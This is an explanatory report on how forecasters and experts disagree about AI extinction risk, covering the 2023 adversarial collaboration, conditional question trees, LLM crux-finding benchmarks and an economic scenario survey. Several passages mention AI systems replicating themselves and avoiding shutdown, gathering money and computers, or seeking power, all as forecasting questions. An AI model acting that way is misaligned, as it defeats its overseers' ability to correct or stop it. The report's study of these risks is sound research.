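|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together. The means did too, but only because the concerned group's mean fell by more than the skeptics' mean. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them.

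Most of the reasons the six gave had little to do with the skeptics. Three, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited the attention that governments and the public had started paying to AI after GPT-4 came out. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. One now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the debate, so it's unclear whether the debate accounted for any of the five-point fall in the median.

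The effect of the news also casts some doubt on the crux scores, because people evidently can't always predict what will change their forecasts. Concerned participants had often predicted that particular AI policies would barely change theirs, yet three of them changed their forecasts because of policy attention. They may have been responding to a general change in mood that no single policy question captured.

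Such modest shifts aren't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run studies together, while the 2023 participants mostly had only each other's arguments to consider.

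### Did the two sides understand each other?

At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's account of the skeptical case closely matched the skeptics' own: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The skeptics also described the concerned case well, naming fast progress, the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and commercial pressure to be careless. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

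This is fairly good evidence that ignorance of the arguments didn't cause the disagreement, at least on the skeptics' side. They had the reading list and put in most of the hours, while the concerned group had no comparable course in the skeptical case. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* would require many things to go right.

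### Would events by 2030 settle it?

The camps disagreed about more than what would happen by 2030, because their forecasts stayed far apart even when they assumed the same events. On all 37 crux questions, one of which ran to 2070, the concerned group's median forecast was at least 13 times the skeptics', whichever answer both groups assumed. The ratio was smallest when both assumed two AI disasters with rising death tolls, which gave medians of 17% for the concerned group and 1.3% for the skeptics.

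The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. This question was expected to reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. But for Blake and Yael, the middle-ranked pair, it was expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

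Most of that 5% expected narrowing comes from the more likely "no", after which the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to about 23%. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. The question's wording is also open to interpretation. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's cross-post on the forum LessWrong asked whether copies of an AI that restart one another would count, or whether the AI would have to break into secure computer clusters.

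Apart from this question, the two camps were mostly watching for different events:

| Event by 2030 | Matters most to | Their chance of it | Skeptics' forecast if it happens | Concerned group's forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 28% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Skeptics | 20% | 0.75% | 25% |
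| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |

Several popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group, who wouldn't have changed their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030, if the US government required testing before AI systems are deployed, or if AI became a partisan issue.

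The skeptics' low starting estimates limit how much any single crux can be expected to change their views. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Several cruxes together might have a larger effect, but the study measured them one at a time. The study is therefore good evidence that no single question on its list would settle the dispute, but weaker evidence about the effect of everything that might happen by 2030.

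### When peers change their minds

Each camp's best crux for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds: superforecasters for the skeptics, and safety researchers for the concerned group.

One explanation is conformity, since people may adjust their views to fit in with their group or defer to it. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers as a source of information. If careful people who now see little danger became worried by 2030, they would probably have learned something alarming. One skeptic, alias Gus, took this view of the safety researchers. Gus wasn't sure it should matter if they changed their minds, and said it would depend on their reasons.

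The scope of the questions alone may explain much of the result. A question about METR's tests covers one kind of evidence, while a question about what superforecasters will think in 2030 covers every kind of evidence that might change their minds. The superforecaster question would probably score well even if nobody felt pressure to conform.

The wording also exaggerates how little the skeptics trust safety researchers. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts at all if the researchers halved their estimates, but someone already at 0.1% has little room to become less worried. The question about superforecasters asked about higher risk estimates instead. A fairer comparison would also ask skeptics how their forecasts would change if the researchers *doubled* their estimates.

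To test whether participants are responding to new evidence or conforming to their peers, organisers could describe the same evidence to everyone and tell only half of them that their peers had changed their minds. If only the evidence matters, both halves should give similar forecasts.

### Different futures after 2030

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median estimate was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

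The skeptics gave several reasons for the centuries in between. Some important tasks might still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Physical abilities might lag behind mental ones, and developers might run out of useful training data. Society might also build powerful AI but not deploy it widely. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%. These arguments date from spring 2023, when GPT-4 was new.

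The camps disagreed much less about the probability of a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the human population or causing average well-being to fall below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
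| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The last row implies that the concerned group sees a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the skeptics 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the groups spread these similar totals differently over time. They count timing as one of several sources of the disagreement, along with how likely AI is to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. But the thousand-year question both extends the original deadline and adds milder outcomes. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 167 times the skeptics'. Adding the milder outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio to less than 5, and then extending the deadline to 3023 cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, though, adding the milder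 outcomes widens the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the deadline then narrows it to 10.

The similar totals may also reflect different worries. By 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction, compared with the skeptics' 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, that people would misuse AI in ways that severely reduce well-being. Adding different outcomes together can hide disagreements like these, just as averaging people's forecasts can.

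Participants also disagreed within their own camps about what future events would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about AI and eight would become less worried. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very capable AI, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

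### Different ways of reasoning

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humanity would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

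A concerned participant with the alias Teshi explained how this affects the arithmetic. Skeptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are four such steps and each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.16%. Concerned people list what must go right for humanity to survive. If there are three such steps and each has a 90% chance, humanity has a 73% chance of surviving, so the risk is 27%. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the two groups' starting medians. Both sides multiply correctly, so they need to discuss why survival or extinction should be the default.

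Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a difference in worldview, and say the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the announcement objected that nobody knows whether the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects. If they reason this way only about AI, it may be special pleading. Another commenter thought the burden of proof explained the group's emphasis on theory, because anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on it.

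The first commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe in the danger, since the danger would make their work enormously important. Superforecasters could also be biased. They earned their reputations on questions that were open for 214 days on average, and a habit of expecting little change may serve them better over months than over a century.

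The study covered only one topic, so it can't settle this argument. The worldview explanation fits what participants wrote, but the main support for it is that the other explanations fall short. Having the same people discuss another long-range dispute, unrelated to AI, would test the worldview explanation better.

### How the choice of participants affects the results

Recruiting people with estimates below 1% and above 10% left out those in between and also made participants less likely to change their minds. The skeptics had already spent months in the 2022 tournament, where Karger and colleagues report that neither side changed the other's views much. Anyone persuaded by the arguments there would no longer have qualified as a skeptic.

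Opinion was also correlated with expertise. Every concerned participant was a domain expert, and nine of the 11 skeptics were generalists. The differences between the groups could therefore come from their views on AI, their professional habits, or both. A better design would include more skeptical AI researchers and some concerned superforecasters.

Recruiting through the funder was a sensible way to find people who could argue well for concern. But Open Philanthropy's staff probably recommended people whose arguments they already respected, and the organisers also searched within the effective altruism community, so the 11 represent one well-connected part of the concerned camp.

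With 11 people on each side, replacing a few of them could also have changed the order of the cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that many of the questions can't be reliably ranked against one another. Views also varied widely within each camp. By the end, the most worried skeptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned camp put it at 2.4%, so these two were much closer to each other than to most of their own groups.

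### A joint statement in 2025

Two years later, another pair of opposed camps tried a different approach. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did.

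That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which the two camps revised until both accepted it. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The statement has 11 points of agreement. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still book flights unreliably in 2029. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very fast.

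They also agreed that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They agreed that the world won't be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for it of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon, because they think building it would require slow feedback from the real world.

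In the 2023 study, both camps expected powerful AI but disagreed about how dangerous it would be. In 2025 the main dispute was over whether a much stronger kind of AI would arrive soon. The later agreement is looser, however, since two people can agree that the world "won't be normal" and still give very different chances of disaster. The 2025 statement also has few probabilities and came from people looking for common ground, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone's forecast changed.

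The two camps still name different cruxes. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI improving itself is a crux for Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, but not for them, because they think obstacles outside the technology would still hold AI back. But Asterisk quotes them conceding that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. If that would change their forecast, it is a crux for them too, though perhaps a weak one.

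Ordinary technical progress is a weaker test. *q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), an update to the *AI 2027* forecasts, estimates that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities improve quickly.

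## Building conditional question trees

The 2023 study scored its cruxes one at a time, so its results can't show how an event in 2030 would change the meaning of another in 2050. A conditional tree can, because it orders cruxes by date and has a separate forecast for each combination of answers. McCaslin and colleagues developed a procedure for building such trees and tried it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

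### From an interview to a tree

As in any search for cruxes, the interviewer first asks the expert to forecast the ultimate question and name an early event, at least 10% likely, that would change the forecast a lot. To build a tree, the interviewer then asks the expert to suppose that this event has happened and name another for a later date. After two or three rounds, the expert has described a path of increasingly alarming events. The default dates were 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these were too late for experts who expected powerful AI soon, so interviewers let experts choose their own.

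The labels on the finished questions suggest that one expert's path had three steps. By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or accessing their money. By 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and a panel of experts judges that the world's response hasn't made a repeat less likely. By 2070, there is still no AGI that passes tests of alignment.

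An interview produces only one path through the tree. It leaves out what the expert would expect if the first event didn't happen, and the interviewers often didn't ask exactly how likely each event was, which they later regretted. Question writers then add deadlines and resolution rules, and forecasters estimate each event's probability and its effect on the ultimate question. The organisers have to drop the questions with a low value of information (VOI) before asking about combinations of events, because every extra question doubles the number of paths.

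### A worked example

Here is an invented tree with two levels. The ultimate question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The early event is that AI does most AI research by 2035, and the later one is that by 2050 developers struggle to shut down an AI that has been gathering money and computers. A concerned camp gives these numbers:

| AI does most AI research by 2035? | Shutdown struggle by 2050? | Chance of this path | Chance of catastrophe on this path | Contribution |
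|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | Yes (60%) | 30% | 50% | 15 points |
| Yes (50%) | No (40%) | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| No (50%) | Yes (20%) | 10% | 30% | 3 points |
| No (50%) | No (80%) | 40% | 2.5% | 1 point |

Multiplying along each path and adding the products gives an overall forecast of 20%. The camp can also work out what its forecast will be in 2035. If AI is doing most AI research by then, the forecast will be 60% × 50% + 40% × 5%, or 32%. If not, it will be 8%. By the VOI measure, learning the 2035 answer alone would remove about 10% of the camp's uncertainty, and learning both answers would remove 29%.

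Now a skeptical camp fills in the same tree:

| Forecast | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research by 2035 | 50% | 40% |
| Shutdown struggle by 2050, if it does | 60% | 10% |
| Shutdown struggle by 2050, if it doesn't | 20% | 5% |
| Catastrophe after yes and yes | 50% | 40% |
| Catastrophe after yes and no | 5% | 2.5% |
| Catastrophe after no and yes | 30% | 30% |
| Catastrophe after no and no | 2.5% | 1% |
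| **Overall chance of catastrophe** | **20%** | **4%** |

To find where the camps part, give the concerned camp the skeptics' numbers at one stage and leave its other numbers alone. With the skeptics' forecast for 2035, its overall figure falls only from 20% to 17.6%. With their forecasts for 2050 it falls to 6.7%, and with their forecasts for the final step it falls to 15.9%. (These reductions add up to more than the 16-point gap because the stages multiply together, so they are only a rough guide.)

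The camps therefore disagree mainly about whether there will be a shutdown struggle. A "yes" on the 2035 question would still leave their estimates far apart, at 32% and about 6%. If both events happen, the estimates will be 50% and 40%, which is close to agreement.

With other numbers, the camps would have disagreed at a different point in the tree. If they differed mostly about the 2035 question, they could expect to be much closer once it resolved. If they gave both events the same probabilities and disagreed only about the final step, they couldn't expect any answer on the tree to bring them closer, so they would have to look for different questions or argue about the final step directly.

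### What a tree leaves out

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network. The simplification makes it easy to teach, and McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes.

A full network can leave out the arrow between two questions with no direct link, which saves a lot of work. Suppose there are ten events in a row, each depending only on the one before, and the ultimate question depends only on the tenth. Describing this takes 21 probabilities in a network but 2,047 in a tree, because a tree can't show that the earlier answers no longer matter.

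Trees also leave out hidden causes. Reckless competition between companies might make both events in the worked example more likely, but the tree shows this only as a higher chance of the second event after the first. If a government prevented the first event, the second might still be just as likely, because the competition would remain. The interviewers didn't ask experts to limit themselves to causes, so their trees are much better suited to warning of danger than to choosing a policy. Trees also lose detail about timing. On a tree with a 2035 deadline, an event in 2036 looks the same as one that never happens.

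### The AI-risk case study

The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The team interviewed 21 experts and, because most of them were very worried about AI, added three superforecasters who weren't. The 24 interviews led to 75 questions. Eight skeptical superforecasters, all participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, rated the questions quickly and then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question.

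They eventually rated 13 questions from the interviews in this slower way, along with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten website questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored about 1.2% on average and those from the websites about 0.12%. McCaslin and colleagues describe this tenfold difference as "nine times more" informative (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if there were no real difference). The gap was slightly larger for questions due between 2040 and 2070, but it could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

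The scores in this table are percentages of the maximum VOI, averaged over each group. The first seven questions came from the interviews and the last two from the websites.

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response fails | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, money or other basics by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
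| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI by 2050 because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts say by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
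| A project to align superintelligent AI succeeds | 0.28% | Not asked |
| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The comparison is encouraging but not quite fair, because the team had screened most of the interview questions for how informative they were but chose the website questions for how many people had forecast on them. Website users pick questions they enjoy or care about, and nobody had asked them to look for signs of extinction. Two of the ten website questions, about AI films and chess, scored 0.00%. A better test would pay experts to suggest cruxes without a tree and see whether theirs scored as well. The result supports asking experts for cruxes but provides little evidence about the tree format.

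It also holds only for skeptics. The experts rated just two of the website questions and ranked the one about human-level intelligence third out of 13.

The interviews brought up subjects that the websites had neglected. Alignment and harm from AI each made up 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions, compared with 12% and 7% on the websites. A team member also checked 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment and found that existing website questions fully or mostly covered only two.

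### Two camps, two diagrams

The superforecasters' tree has four events: the feasible pathogens, the shut-out from voting and other basics, the failed response to mass deaths, and the power-seeking AI. Seven people gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of these events. On average, they put the chance of extinction at 0.94%, rising to about 10% if all four events happened and falling to about 0.3% if none did.

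The superforecasters gave the combination of feasible pathogens and mass deaths only a 2.8% chance, so even though it would raise the forecast to 6.2%, it accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on the tree. The tree also doesn't represent any one person's views, because the team averaged the probabilities of the paths separately from the forecasts at the end of them. One person's forecast had also risen from 1% to 4.2% since the main survey, which by itself adds almost half a percentage point to the average of seven forecasts.

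Each concerned expert had time for only a few randomly chosen questions, so they never filled in a tree. Their diagram instead shows three separate cruxes side by side, starting from an average forecast of 17%. The most informative crux was whether any aligned AGI would exist by 2070.

The groups' forecasts would tend to move in opposite directions on that question. If there were no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts' forecasts would rise by about half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI. The experts may have pictured powerful AI that nobody could control. Splitting the question in two, with AGI on one level of the tree and its alignment on the next, would show whether these interpretations explain the difference.

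The experts also expected to learn much more from later events, and little from those by 2030. Including the two website questions they rated, their scores averaged 5.9% for questions due between 2040 and 2070 but 0.63% for those due by 2030. The superforecasters' averages for the two periods were close to each other.

Because the groups didn't complete the same tree, their forecasts can be compared stage by stage only for single questions. For example, superforecasters gave a 38% chance that a power-seeking AI would be shut down by 2050, and experts gave 54%. The experts' 17% forecast for the final outcome would rise to roughly 24% if the shutdown happened and fall to 10% if it didn't. If they adopted the superforecasters' 38% and kept everything else, their forecast would still be about 15%, about 60 times the superforecasters' 0.25% in that survey. On this question, at least, most of the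 disagreement is about how likely the final outcome is given whether the shutdown happens.

### How far to trust the scores

Only four to six experts answered each question, so single raters had a large influence on the experts' scores. Single raters also had a large influence on the superforecasters' scores. One superforecaster gave the shut-out from voting and other basics a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their total extinction risk therefore came from scenarios with the shut-out, and their answers gave the question a score of 25%. Their quick answers two months earlier had given it 1.8%. The other seven superforecasters' scores for the question averaged about 0.5%.

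For the 2030 questions, the quick screening scores had almost no correlation with the slower ones (0.03). Every superforecaster's quick answers gave the question about deep learning revenue a score of zero, but it ranked third overall in the slower ratings. The question at the top of the final list had failed the screening, and the team added it back later. The screening used the median rater's score, and most of this question's score comes from one person, which would explain why it failed. Choosing a mean or a median can therefore change which events appear on the tree.

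It can even be unclear whether an event should make experts more or less worried. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that experts would be more worried after an AI system shut people out of public life, since the shock might push governments to act. The institute replied that the sample was very small and that such an incident might not provoke much reaction. It added that the concerned group in its adversarial collaboration, which included many of the same people, had lowered its forecast when asked to imagine escalating AI disasters.

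McCaslin and colleagues advise readers not to put much weight on the rankings, and that seems right. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

The method also takes a lot of work. Eight people helped write the questions, and rating all 75 properly, at 20 minutes per question, would have taken each forecaster 25 hours. Experts were happy to suggest events but much less keen to rate them. A few, mostly older professors, wouldn't keep to the interview format, and the writers sometimes couldn't turn what they said into questions. The team recommends writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models or paid crowds for some of the work.

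### Can language models do the work?

An early trial took place at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference. Half the participants wrote cruxes for hard questions, such as what share of married couples worldwide will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged them by making forecasts. The judges also saw cruxes from a version of GPT-3.5 that the organisers had trained for the task, without knowing which cruxes came from the model. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* reports that the judges found the model's cruxes more informative on average than the human ones, but stresses that the trial was very small.

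Writing a question that forecasters can use is a separate skill. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, Adler (2025) asked four leading chatbots for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia has a veto. Gemini assumed that exact casualty counts would be available, and Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without explaining how to measure it. These are real faults, although Adler runs the question-writing team at Good Judgment and so has an interest in finding them.

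Checking draft questions seems to screen out many of the flawed ones. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from news articles and company forecasts. Language models with web access draft questions, and others reject any that are trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve. The system wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. Judging by a sample of 100 that a human expert checked, about 4% of the kept questions had no valid answer, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and the system resolved about 95% correctly.

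Bosse and colleagues also tested something close to one level of a tree. For each of 500 questions, one model wrote three to five subquestions, a second model researched and forecast them, and a third then made the main forecast. The average Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The study didn't test spending equal effort on the main question alone, so some of the gain may have come from the additional research, which was also two days more recent. The system doesn't yet write conditional questions, and the study didn't measure VOI.

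*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of automatic crux-finding. It gave eight language models 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that should be settled within about a month. The model's score depended on how far the betting price moved between the day before the crux was settled and the day after. Using price changes avoids asking people to guess how much they would change their minds, which is the weakest part of the interview method.

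The models did poorly. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with an average of 0.007 for picking a moment at random. Only two others, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, clearly beat random timing. Someone who knew in advance when the price would move most would have scored 0.129, though no forecaster could expect to match that. More capable models generally scored higher, so newer models may well do better.

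Small differences in wording greatly affected how well a crux scored. One market was about whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025. Several models generated the arrest of a suspect as the crux, and when French police announced two arrests, the price of "yes" jumped from about 24% to 43%. Another model's crux required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when the price had already adjusted, so that crux scored 0.002 bits instead of 0.135. Question writers who tighten a rule to avoid disputes can easily miss the informative event in the same way.

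None of this work has produced a conditional tree. Dai and colleagues tested one crux per question over a few weeks. *CHAIN* (2026) describes a system in which a language model maps causes and their timing before making a forecast, but the system gives a probability only for the final event, not for the steps in between. None of this work has tested whether a model can find cruxes for two opposed camps, either. A betting price is a pooled forecast, so a crux that made one camp more worried and the other less might hardly move the price.

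## Using scenarios to locate disagreement about AI

A conditional tree splits the future at every event, so it soon needs more forecasts than most people will give. A scenario survey needs far fewer. Its organisers describe a few possible futures, ask each expert how likely each one is, and then ask for the same set of forecasts under each future. The answers show whether experts disagree about how AI will develop or about the effects a given development would have.

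Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used this design to study the American economy. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs labs that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
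| Freelance programming | Does half the jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all the jobs that take five days | Outperforms every freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |

The scenarios cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it, since regulation or habit could delay adoption. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Progress might be uneven, so respondents considered which scenario would match best overall.

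### What the five groups forecast

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of the results combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". About 3% of the experts invited finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues therefore weighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which made little difference.

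On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The table shows median forecasts for growth and for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
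| Annual growth 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation in 2050, overall forecast | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Participation was 62% in February 2026, so the economists forecast a fall of seven points if AI progress is rapid. Participation would also fall to 59.2% with slow progress, mainly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.2 points to AI, which is about 11 million people at today's population. They round this to 10 million and call it "roughly half" of the fall, though 4.2 out of 7 is 60%. The estimate is rough because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

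Economists expected considerable progress in AI, but their overall forecast for economic growth was only 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing and shortages of energy and chips. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they expected growth of 3.5%, which is below the 4.06% average from 1951 to 1973.

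People disagreed more within groups than between them. For growth to 2029 under rapid progress, the four medians in the table differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. Among economists alone, the lower and upper quartiles were 2.9% and 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

### Splitting the variance

To find out where the disagreement comes from, Karger and colleagues divide the variance of the forecasts into four parts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Here are two invented experts, with standard deviations that show how unsure they are about growth in each case:

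| | Lena | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 30% | 10% |
| Growth if progress is rapid | 6%, standard deviation 2 | 4%, standard deviation 2 |
| Growth otherwise | 2%, standard deviation 1 | 2%, standard deviation 1 |

Imagine picking an expert *I* at random, drawing a scenario *R* using that expert's probabilities, and then drawing a growth rate *Y* from the expert's distribution for that scenario. The law of total variance splits the variance of *Y* into the average variance within the scenarios and the variance between the scenarios' means. Writing E for an average and V for a variance:

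V(*Y*) = E[V(*Y* | *R*)] + V(E[*Y* | *R*])

The same law splits the variance within a scenario into the experts' own uncertainty about growth and their disagreement about it:

V(*Y* | *R*) = E[V(*Y* | *R*, *I*) | *R*] + V(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)

That leaves the variance between scenarios. Let *p*ᵢ be one expert's chance of rapid progress, *p* the average chance, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the pooled growth forecasts with and without rapid progress. Then:

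V(E[*Y* | *R*]) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)²

If expert *i* gives a scenario probability *p*ᵢ, and *p* is the average of these probabilities, then *p*(1 − *p*) equals the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) plus the variance of *p*ᵢ. The first term measures the experts' individual uncertainty about the scenario, and the second measures their disagreement about it.

Lena thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Karl does, so her forecast gets three-quarters of the weight in that scenario. The pooled forecast if progress is rapid is therefore 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 4%, or 5.5%, compared with 2% if it is not.

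| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 1² | 1.60 | 43% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × (6 − 4)² | 0.15 | 4% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 0.15 × (5.5 − 2)² | 1.84 | 50% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.01 × (5.5 − 2)² | 0.12 | 3% |

Lena and Karl's disagreement about the speed of AI progress therefore matters almost as much as their disagreement about its effects. But if they both thought rapid progress would bring growth of only 3%, the same disagreement about how likely it is would contribute only 0.01 to the variance, because rapid progress would barely affect growth.

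### Do economists disagree about AI or about economics?

These are the shares for the real economists:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
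| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between experts is about what would happen within a scenario. For growth in 2030, this accounts for roughly 50 times as much variance as disagreement about which scenario will occur. Variance exaggerates the contrast because it squares differences. The corresponding standard deviations are about 0.6 and 0.08 percentage points of growth, a ratio of about seven.

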